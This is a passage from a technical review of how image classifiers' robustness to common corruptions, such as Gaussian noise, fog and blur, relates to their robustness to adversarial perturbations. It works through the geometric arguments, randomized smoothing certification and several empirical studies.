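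Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on particular bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they kept one band intact and scrambled the phases of all the other waves, which preserved the strength of every wave but destroyed the shapes outside the chosen band. They confirmed from the perturbation spectra that the networks had shifted towards the intended bands.

Despite the correlation of 0.98, networks pushed towards the human band were less robust than ordinarily trained networks, and a stronger push reduced their robustness further. Pushing networks towards low frequencies improved robustness modestly at most. Networks pushed towards both bands were also less robust than ordinarily trained ones, although their frequency profile was the closest to that of the brain-guided networks.

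Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequency is probably a by-product of learning more human-like internal representations, not the main cause of the robustness. Scrambled images are unnatural, so training on them may do some harm that hides part of the benefit of a frequency bias. But the networks pushed towards low frequencies shifted much further than the brain-guided ones and gained much less robustness, which is hard to explain if the shift itself made the brain-guided networks robust.

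## Why rare errors in noise mean close adversarial examples

If a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a small photograph, an attacker can probably make it fail with a change more than twenty times smaller than the noise. Ford and colleagues therefore argue that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as we should expect from the error rates in Gaussian noise. This is the strongest case for treating corruption robustness and adversarial robustness as one problem. The argument depends on the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions and does not involve spatial frequency.

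### The distance to a flat boundary

An image with $d$ colour values can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. If the boundary near a clean image is a flat plane at distance $r$, and every point beyond it is an error, then the error set is a half-space. In that case, the shortest adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to the plane and has length $r$.

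Now add Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. Let $w$ be the direction that points straight at the plane, scaled to length 1. The noise moves the image towards the plane by

$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i .$$

A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. Its variance here is $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2=\sigma^2$, whatever the direction $w$ and however many colour values the image has. The classifier fails when this movement exceeds $r$, so its error rate $\mu$ on noisy copies of the image is

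$$\mu=\mathbb{P}(w\cdot\delta>r)=\Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so with $\sigma=0.1$ the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, which for a CIFAR-10 image is $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54. The adversarial perturbation is 24 times shorter than the noise. In three dimensions, typical noise would have a length of 0.17 and would not reach the nearest error.

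The gap arises because all $d$ directions contribute to the length of the noise, but only one of them leads straight to the boundary. Noise of length 5.54 typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the plane.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had found the same geometry by asking how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. They proved that for a linear classifier this distance is usually of the order of $\sqrt d\,r$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation. An attacker who can only combine $m$ random directions needs a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/m}\;r$. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, that is only about ten times the length of the shortest one.

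### The error rate that robustness requires

The formula also gives the maximum error rate in noise that a classifier can have if it is to be safe from small perturbations. The table uses $\sigma=0.1$ and assumes a flat boundary.

| Error rate on noisy copies | Distance to the nearest error | Expected errors in 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 1 |
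| 0.01% | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

The usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. To have no error within that distance of an image, a classifier can fail on at most about 3 in 10 million noisy copies of it. A researcher who tests a thousand copies would almost certainly see no errors whether the true rate was 3 in 10 million or 1 in a million. At the lower rate, the researcher would need to test about 2.4 million copies for an even chance of seeing an error.

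Distance also grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the rate from 1% to 1 in a million, a factor of 10,000, only doubles the distance.

These rates apply to a single image. An average error rate of 1% could come from a network that always fails on 1% of images and never on the others, which would leave most images safe. Ford and colleagues checked this with a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on noise with $\sigma=0.1$. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. If the boundaries were flat, each of those images would have an error within a distance of 0.31, well inside the usual budget.

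Training on noise leaves the error rate far above the required level. With $\sigma=0.15$, a network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### How flat real boundaries are

A neural network's boundary is curved, so the formula might not apply to it. Fawzi and colleagues extended their proof to curved boundaries under a strict condition. They measured curvature by the size of the balls that fit against the boundary from either side, since larger balls fit against a flatter boundary. For the result to hold with a random 1% of the dimensions, the balls must have a radius of at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. For one random direction and an ImageNet-sized image, the radius must be more than 750,000 times that distance.

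They could not measure this curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries, which looked almost straight except where three regions met. They also compared the predicted $\sqrt{d/m}\;r$ with measured distances for four networks on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The average measured distance was within 10% of the prediction for every network, down to $m=d/100$. This supports the formula for an attacker with some choice of direction, but the comparison did not include purely random directions.

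For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the level of Gaussian noise at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested standard and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, with its nearest errors farther away than its accuracy in noise implied. Both kinds of training improved accuracy in noise and increased the distance to the nearest error, but training on noise had the larger effect on accuracy and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

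PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones. Individual images also deviate from the overall pattern. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of the panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula gives a distance of 0.25 to the nearest "poodle" error, and PGD found one at 0.19. But the same photograph had an "indri" error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance the formula gives for "poodle". The formula applies to one boundary at a time, and an attacker can choose whichever is nearest.

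For one CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues report an error rate of 0.21% at $\sigma=0.04$ and a predicted distance of 0.081 to the nearest error. The formula gives 0.115 for that rate and 0.081 for a rate of 2.1%, so the reported rate may have a misplaced decimal point. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.159.

One network clearly broke the pattern. Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained a network on MNIST, and it resisted small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations well. In noise, however, it did worse than a standard network on three of the four kinds that Ford and colleagues tried:

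| MNIST test images | Standard (%) | Adversarially trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.3$ | 96.9 | 78.2 |
| Pepper noise | 81.4 | 27.5 |
| Gaussian noise limited to the 100 main directions of variation | 63.3 | 47.1 |
| Random smooth shifts of the pixels | 89.5 | 93.2 |

The network seems to have learned to turn each pixel into pure black or pure white. This works on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are already close to one or the other. If the cut-off is at 0.5, for example, changing every black pixel by 0.3 has no effect, but Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ pushes about 5% of black pixels over the cut-off and turns them white. Such a network ignores many small changes made together but reacts to a few large ones, so its decision boundary is far from flat. The same method would not work on colour photographs, because their pixels take many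 intermediate values.

### A bound that holds for any error set

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming anything about the shape of the boundary. An isoperimetric problem is to find the shape with the smallest edge for its size. In a flat plane, that shape is a circle. For Gaussian noise, the size of an error set is the probability $\mu$ that a noisy image lands in it. Among error sets with the same $\mu$, a half-space has the fewest noisy images near its edge.

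Let $q$ be the distribution of noisy copies of one image and $E$ the error set. Then for any distance $t\ge0$,

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}\big[d(x,E)\le t\big]\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+t/\sigma\big).$$

The right-hand side reaches one half when $t=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so at least half of the noisy images lie within that distance of an error. This is the same distance as in the half-space formula. For any classifier with a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the noisy images have an error within 0.23, and at least 99.6% have one within 0.5.

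However, the inequality does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ nearly always has a length close to 5.54, and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time. The typical noisy copy is then only about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one, too far for any attack with a normal budget to succeed. The theorem alone therefore cannot prove that clean images have close adversarial examples. To show that they do, Ford and colleagues rely on their measurements, which found that real boundaries are usually flat enough.

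They also tested how close real networks come to the limit set by the inequality. They ran 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies of an image and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was already close to the largest possible at their error rates. Adversarial training increased the distance mainly by reducing errors in noise. A network near the limit can move errors much further from noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise.

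### Noise as a check on defences

A defence that moves errors away from clean images should usually improve accuracy in noise. If it moves an image's nearest error from a distance of 0.1 to 0.3, the error rate in noise with $\sigma=0.1$ should fall from 16% to 0.13%, assuming a flat boundary. If the rate stays at 16%, the defence has probably hidden the error from gradient-based attacks without moving it.

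Ford and colleagues tested ImageNet defences with gradient masking, and the results fit this pattern. The defences altered the image before classifying it, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or by randomly resizing and padding it. None improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, although training on noise did.

This test can also mislead. The MNIST network would fail it despite being robust to small $\ell_\infty$ changes. A network trained on noise can pass it and still have many errors within the attacker's budget, because accuracy in noise must be almost perfect before those errors disappear.

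In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use much the same geometry to warn against relying on noise. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial perturbations for 90% of test images. For each of these images, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as long as the adversarial one. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error on only 2.6% of the images. With random perturbations up to ten times as long, the figure was 41%, compared with 2.5% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

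Sutton and colleagues prove that, near a flat boundary, the chance of finding an error at random falls exponentially as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. They hold the total length of the noise fixed, so the noise per colour value shrinks as $d$ grows and errors soon become too rare to find. This is compatible with the formula of Ford and colleagues, which does not contain $d$, because they hold the noise per colour value fixed instead. The total length then grows with $\sqrt d$ and the error rate does not change. Errors in strong noise are good evidence of close adversarial examples, but finding no errors in weaker noise is hardly any evidence of safety.

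Random errors were also much more common in these experiments than they would be if the boundaries were flat. At ten times the adversarial length, 2,000 random tries should produce an error on about 3 in 100,000 CIFAR-10 images, but they produced one on 41%. The boundaries may be curved, or the attack may have missed the nearest errors. If the nearest errors were half as far away as measured, the formula would give several errors in every 2,000 tries.

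*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar difference between random and worst-case perturbations in linear regression. As the number of dimensions grows, the loss in performance from most random perturbations disappears, but the loss from the worst one does not.

### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to use noise that gives a guarantee for clean images. They replace the original classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, which makes many noisy copies of an image, labels each with $f$, and returns the most common label:

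$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)=c\big),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer of $g$. For example, take $\sigma=0.25$ and suppose that $f$ labels 98% of noisy copies "panda" and the remaining 2% "indri". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.98)$ is 2.05 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.02)$ is −2.05, the radius is $0.125\times4.11$, or 0.51. An attacker who stays within that radius cannot change the smoothed answer from "panda", even with full knowledge of the network.

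The proof works by finding the $f$ that would be easiest to attack. Adding a perturbation of length $s$ moves the centre of the noise by $s$. Among all classifiers that label a share $p_A$ of the original noisy copies "panda", the one that does so least often after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Its share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-s/\sigma)$. With two classes, "panda" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means $s<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ keeps at least this share, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

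The guarantee covers only the majority vote. $f$ itself can still misclassify the clean image, and it may have adversarial examples much closer than $R$. The vote gives the right label only if $f$ usually recognises objects in heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained $f$ on images with added Gaussian noise.

The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Guaranteeing a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 copies even if they all get the same label, because no finite sample can prove that $p_A$ is exactly 1.

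They certified 500 ImageNet images this way. Certified accuracy is the share of images that $g$ labels correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius.

| Radius | Clean accuracy of $g$ (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one colour value by its full range, or 1,000 values by eight steps out of 255 each. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the object, so accuracy falls. These results are from 2019. Later work kept the method, and *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes it as the state of the art for certifying $\ell_2$ robustness.

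Sutton and colleagues also criticise methods that certify robustness by adding noise, because finding an adversarial example of $f$ at random can take an enormous number of samples. Smoothing doesn't need to find one, because it estimates how often $f$ gives its most common label under noise, and rare errors don't change which label that is.

### Larger images

Some theorists have argued that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable for every classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the basic idea that an error set of tiny probability can still lie close to most points. Proving such theorems requires knowing how images are distributed. The isoperimetric argument avoids this problem because it applies to Gaussian noise, whose distribution is known exactly.

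Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined whether photographs meet the conditions of one such theorem, by Shafahi and co-authors. For a class of images with a maximum density of $U$, the theorem says that an image is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

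$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If a class fills only a tiny part of the space of possible images, $U$ is enormous and the bound is uninformative because it falls below zero. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially with the number of colour values, far too fast for the theorem to apply. The estimate is rough because they had to create thousands of altered copies of each class's images to make it. It also doesn't show that robust classifiers exist, because they require the classes to lie far enough apart as well.

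To measure this in practice, they then resized the same photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, using four architectures with and without three kinds of defence. For each network, they found the mean squared change per colour value that let PGD fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this value for the most robust network at each size, with the corresponding $\ell_2$ length.

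| Images | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Length, 64 pixels | Length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images, by generator | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The paper concludes that adversarial examples become easier to make as images get larger, because the mean squared change needed falls by a factor of between 6 and more than 20. But the larger images have 39 times as many colour values, so the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if the distance to the nearest error had stayed the same. Because it fell by less, the distance must have increased for these networks. This agrees with the half-space picture, in which high dimension makes an adversarial perturbation small relative to the image and to random noise without bringing the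 boundary any closer.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the images or the design of the networks. Training may be another obstacle. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems where a robust classifier exists but a broad family of algorithms cannot find it efficiently.

### Why fog, blur and contrast are different

Gaussian noise is unusual because it spreads evenly over all directions. Whichever direction the nearest boundary lies in, the noise moves the image towards it by a random amount with the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, so we can infer the distance to the boundary from the error rate without knowing the direction.

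Now suppose that a corruption adds an average change $a$ plus normally distributed variation with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much it varies in each direction. For a flat boundary at distance $r$ in direction $w$, the error rate becomes

$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot a-r}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}}\right).$$

For Gaussian noise, $a$ is zero and the square root equals $\sigma$ in every direction, which gives the earlier formula. For a fog-like corruption, both $a$ and the square root depend on $w$. For example, suppose two networks each have their nearest boundary 0.5 away, and the variation towards each boundary has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the average fog moves the image 0.6 towards the first network's boundary but parallel to the second's, the first network fails on 98% of foggy copies and the second almost never fails. An attacker needs the same perturbation length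 for both networks, even though their error rates in fog are very different. Real fog is more complicated, since it also depends on the photograph.

Contrast and blur may involve no randomness once their strength is fixed. In a CIFAR-10 image whose colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25, halving the contrast moves the image by about 6.9. If the network then fails, we know only that an error exists within that distance of the clean image. Gaussian noise with a length of 5.54 and a 1% error rate suggested a much closer error, at a distance of 0.23, because its length was spread over thousands of independent directions.

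Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise. On CIFAR-10, the nearest errors were further from clean images for their adversarially trained network than for the standard network, but the adversarially trained network misclassified many more images with heavy fog or very low contrast.

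## Whether corruption-robust models withstand adversarial attack

Training on common corruptions can make a network much better at recognising corrupted images but leave it almost defenceless against an attacker. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained a network on ten kinds of image change. It kept 97% of its clean accuracy on average under those changes, but 1% under a PGD attack.

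### Training on ten common perturbations

Laugros and colleagues thought ImageNet-C had too many kinds of noise and blur, and noted that it had no shifts, rotations or hidden objects. They started with 17 perturbations and dropped JPEG compression and quantisation (rounding the pixel values), which hardly affected a standard network. They also dropped perturbations that duplicated others. A network trained on defocus blur kept 98% of its accuracy under glass blur, compared with 74% for a standard network, so they kept only one kind of blur. They kept only one kind of noise for the same reason.

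This left Gaussian noise, defocus blur, loss of contrast, changes in brightness and colour, faint periodic artefacts, square obstructions, shifts, rotations and vertical flips. The networks sorted ImageNet photographs into five broad classes: birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. The main results are for ResNet-18, which reached 83% clean accuracy with standard training. Results for ResNet-50 led to the same conclusions.

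They measured robustness to a perturbation $\phi$ as the share of clean accuracy that the network keeps,

$$R^{\phi}=\frac{A_\phi}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $A_\phi$ is accuracy on the perturbed images. For attacks, they drew a separate $\ell_\infty$ budget for each image, between about 1.3/255 and 12.8/255 on the usual pixel scale. The white-box attacks used the gradient of the network under test, and the black-box attacks used the gradient of a separate VGG network.

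| Test | Standard | Trained on the ten perturbations | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten common perturbations, average | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| FGSM, white-box | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| FGSM, black-box | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The white-box scores alone would be weak evidence that the training didn't help, because both networks score so close to zero that a small difference in robustness might not show. But the training also brought no improvement under black-box attacks, which left both networks with most of their accuracy. PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, but this does not matter for a network that PGD already defeats.

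Laugros and colleagues also tested whether this training helps with unfamiliar perturbations. They trained networks on nine of the ten perturbations and tested each network on the one left out. Scores improved only slightly, for instance from 0.81 to 0.83 under Gaussian noise. Given such small gains, it is not surprising that training on all ten doesn't help with perturbations computed to fool the network.

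They conclude that the two kinds of robustness are "independent attributes". The experiment supports this insofar as one can improve greatly without the other. But it compares only a few networks with the same design, so it does not show that the scores are uncorrelated across models in general. Standard and PGD training have equal averages in the first row, but PGD training does better on noise and blur and worse on contrast.

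### Gaussian augmentation

Training on Gaussian noise improves adversarial robustness somewhat. Ford and colleagues drew each training image's noise level at random between zero and a chosen maximum. With a maximum of $\sigma=0.1$, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, excluding Gaussian noise, rose from 76.3% to 81.2%. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 91.1% on speckle noise but fell from 92.2% to 58.9% on contrast. With a maximum of $\sigma=0.4$, the average was 74.7%, slightly worse than with standard training.

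The study measured adversarial robustness with 100 steps of PGD. It reports the accuracies only in a plot and describes the improvement from training on noise as moderate. Adversarial training helped more, even though the adversarially trained network had almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (80.9%) as the noise-trained one. Two networks can therefore have nearly equal corruption scores but differ in how well they resist an attack.

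The half-space argument gives a rough limit on the protection noise can provide. For the CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at $\sigma=0.1$, it implies that about 40% of test images have a misclassified point well within the usual $\ell_2$ budget. If the boundaries are roughly flat, an attacker could therefore reduce the network's accuracy to 60% or less.

Laugros and colleagues also included Gaussian noise in their training, but it did not improve adversarial robustness. Noise was only one of their ten perturbations, so the network saw less of it, and it may have been weaker. Their largest attack budgets were also well above the usual limit for ImageNet. Any of these could explain the result, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which mattered.

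### AugMix, DeepAugment and large-scale pretraining

AugMix applies several random chains of simple operations to a training image, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original. It also trains the network to give similar predictions for the original and the blended versions. DeepAugment passes training images through another neural network that outputs images, and randomly alters that network's internal calculations to produce unusual distortions that would be hard to design by hand.

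Mintun and colleagues found that AugMix clearly reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C, and that adding DeepAugment reduced it further. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 71.7 and a clean accuracy of 76.1% for AugMix. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested had the same clean accuracy and an mCE of 76.7.

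These scores do not directly measure robustness to attacks. The closest evidence is the experiment by Laugros and colleagues, which suggests that a network trained with AugMix or DeepAugment would have little or no accuracy under white-box PGD at the usual budgets. Like the ten perturbations in that experiment, the distortions in both methods are random and do not depend on the weaknesses of the network being trained. AugMix might do slightly better because it penalises changes in the network's predictions, but only across the random versions of each image that it generates.

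Large-scale pretraining improves corruption robustness differently, by exposing a network to far more varied images. On LAION-C's unusual distortions, for example, the large vision transformer EVA-G did far better than a ResNet-50. CLIP-type models are pretrained to match images with their captions, so they can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class, without training on labelled examples of those classes.

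Such models still have adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied how attacks change the internal features of a CLIP model with about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. They collected 10,000 images they had successfully attacked with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02 (about 5/255, slightly above the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255). These images show that pretraining did not remove the weakness. Because the collection contains only successful attacks, it does not measure the model's accuracy under attack or show whether a CLIP model is somewhat harder to fool than a network trained only on ImageNet.

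### The case of adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing was designed as a defence against attacks, but its clearest lasting benefit was on ordinary image changes. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow introduced it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). During training, the method compares the logits (the raw class scores) for a clean image with those for an adversarial version of it, and penalises the difference. With $z(x)$ for the list of logits and $D$ for a measure of the distance between two such lists, the extra term in the loss is

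$$\lambda\,D\big(z(x),\,z(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. A cheaper version, clean logit pairing, applies the penalty to pairs of clean images and needs no attack. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing had the highest accuracy yet on ImageNet under both white-box and black-box attacks.

The claim lasted only a few months. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye, bypassed the defence. The title of another 2018 paper, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, describes gradient masking.

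Hendrycks and Dietterich found that further training a ResNet-50 with adversarial logit pairing lowered its average flip probability on Tiny ImageNet-P by 41%. A second measure, which tracks changes in the network's five most likely labels, fell by 40%. The improvement covered noise, blur, weather and digital changes, and Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that methods rarely generalise so well.

Adversarial logit pairing may do well on this benchmark because it trains a network to keep its scores steady when an image changes slightly, and the flip probability measures how steady the answers are, whether or not they are correct. But a network can be steady under nearly all small changes and still be fooled by a few, which an attacker can search for.

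It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The method also trains on adversarial examples, which can affect robustness to ordinary changes without any pairing. A comparison with a network that had the same adversarial training but no penalty would separate the two effects.

### Robustness in the course of training

If corruption robustness and adversarial robustness rose and fell together during training, that would suggest a common cause. Yang and colleagues found that one aspect of corruption robustness appears early and then fades. They trained networks on clean images and compared each network's internal features for an image with its features for a corrupted copy. In the first few layers, the two sets of features were most similar early in training and less so later.

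They propose two ways to prevent this. The first stops updating the early layers after a certain number of epochs (passes through the training data) while the rest of the network keeps learning. The second trains all the layers for longer, then resets the early ones to a previous state and updates them only slowly. With a ResNet-50, these methods raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5% and 43.1%, respectively.

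One of their tests casts some doubt on the explanation. On a smaller version of ImageNet, they tried stopping the updates at different points between epoch 0 and epoch 40. Every stopping point beat ordinary training, though robustness fell slightly as the stopping point moved later. At epoch 0 the early layers still have their random starting weights, so the benefit may come from preventing these layers from fitting the clean images too closely, rather than from preserving something useful they learned early on.

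Adversarial robustness can also peak early. Yang and colleagues cite work by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2020) on "robust overfitting", in which it declines as training continues. The two findings seem similar, but they don't establish that both kinds of robustness follow the same course. Robust overfitting occurs in adversarial training and affects accuracy on attacked test images, while the fading that Yang and colleagues describe occurs in ordinary training and concerns the features in the first layers.

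Yang and colleagues measured how much the loss rises when an image is perturbed slightly in random directions. Both of their methods reduced this rise, which they interpret as evidence of reliability in the worst case. However, they did not attack their networks, and random perturbations give better evidence about robustness to noise than about robustness to attacks.

A direct test would be to save copies of one network throughout its training and measure each copy's accuracy on ImageNet-C and under AutoAttack. For a network with ordinary training, the attack budget would have to be very small, because at the usual budget every copy's accuracy under AutoAttack would probably be close to zero.

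### Features in superposition

Stevinson and colleagues approach the question from inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose that feature $i$ has the direction $\mathbf v_i$, of length 1, and is present with strength $a_i$. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(\mathbf v_j^\top\mathbf v_i).$$

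The total interference from other features is zero if all the feature directions are at right angles. On ordinary images it is usually small because few features are present at once. An attacker can create unusual combinations of features whose interference adds up enough to cause a wrong answer.

The first test used an artificial task with no images. The input is a list of numbers, a few for each class, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network must compress the list into a small number of dimensions. With two dimensions and two classes, accuracy under attack was 98.7%. With two dimensions and eight classes, which forces the directions to overlap, it fell to 11.1%. More classes also make the task harder, but a network with five dimensions and 20 classes reached 33.5%, so the number of classes alone cannot explain the drop.

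They then added a bottleneck to vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, just before the layer that scores the ten classes. They measured accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The first four columns of the table are their results, averaged over five networks for each bottleneck width, and the last two are calculated from those by division.

| Bottleneck width | Clean (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | PGD (%) | CIFAR-10-C ÷ clean | PGD ÷ clean |
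|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the network's reduced capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability, because it would have lowered both kinds of robustness.

The networks kept about 86% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images at every width. This suggests that the 27-point fall in accuracy on those images came from the bottleneck making the networks worse at recognising objects in general, rather than more sensitive to corruption.

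The table also casts doubt on superposition being the main cause of adversarial examples in these networks. The average overlap between the directions for different classes fell from 0.61 at a width of 2 to 0.12 at a width of 10. If this overlap caused most of the vulnerability, the widest network should have been much more robust, as in the artificial task, but its accuracy under attack was only 2.3 points higher. Stevinson and colleagues do show that the overlap shapes the attacks. At a width of 2, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also changed the scores for horse and ship, in a pattern that the overlaps predicted. But they claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, and they expect attackers to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change. In these transformers, that weakness may lie in earlier layers.

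### How clean accuracy can link the two scores

The two scores can be strongly correlated across models even if the two kinds of robustness have nothing to do with each other. Let $A$ be a model's clean accuracy, $C$ its accuracy on corrupted images and $R$ its accuracy under attack. Write

$$C=cA,\qquad R=sA,$$

where $c$ and $s$ are the shares of clean accuracy that the model keeps. Suppose that three models all have $c=0.85$ and $s=0.5$, and that their clean accuracies are 80%, 85% and 90%. Their accuracies on corrupted images are then 68%, 72.3% and 76.5%, and their accuracies under attack are 40%, 42.5% and 45%. The correlation between $C$ and $R$ is 1, but only because some of the models recognise objects better than others.

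Similarly, in the superposition experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and accuracy under PGD have a correlation of 0.996 across the four bottleneck widths, although accuracy on CIFAR-10-C varies far more. Both also have a correlation above 0.99 with clean accuracy. No network in the experiment resisted PGD well, so the correlation between the two robustness scores does not show that corruption robustness protects against attacks.

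One way to correct for this is to compute the partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related once the influence of a third has been removed:

$$r_{CR\cdot A}=\frac{r_{CR}-r_{CA}\,r_{RA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CA}^2)(1-r_{RA}^2)}}.$$

Here $r_{CR}$ is the ordinary correlation between $C$ and $R$, and $r_{CA}$ and $r_{RA}$ are their correlations with clean accuracy. If $r_{CA}=0.9$, $r_{RA}=0.8$ and $r_{CR}=0.72$, the partial correlation is zero. The method needs many more models than the four widths above, and it assumes the relationships are roughly linear.

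This matters for the correlation between the two scores that Croce and colleagues found on RobustBench, where clean accuracy often rose too. The choice of models also matters, because nearly all standard networks have near-zero accuracy at the usual attack budgets. A comparison limited to them could not reveal a correlation even if some were harder to attack than others. Measuring the distance to each image's nearest error, or using a smaller budget, would show more of these differences.

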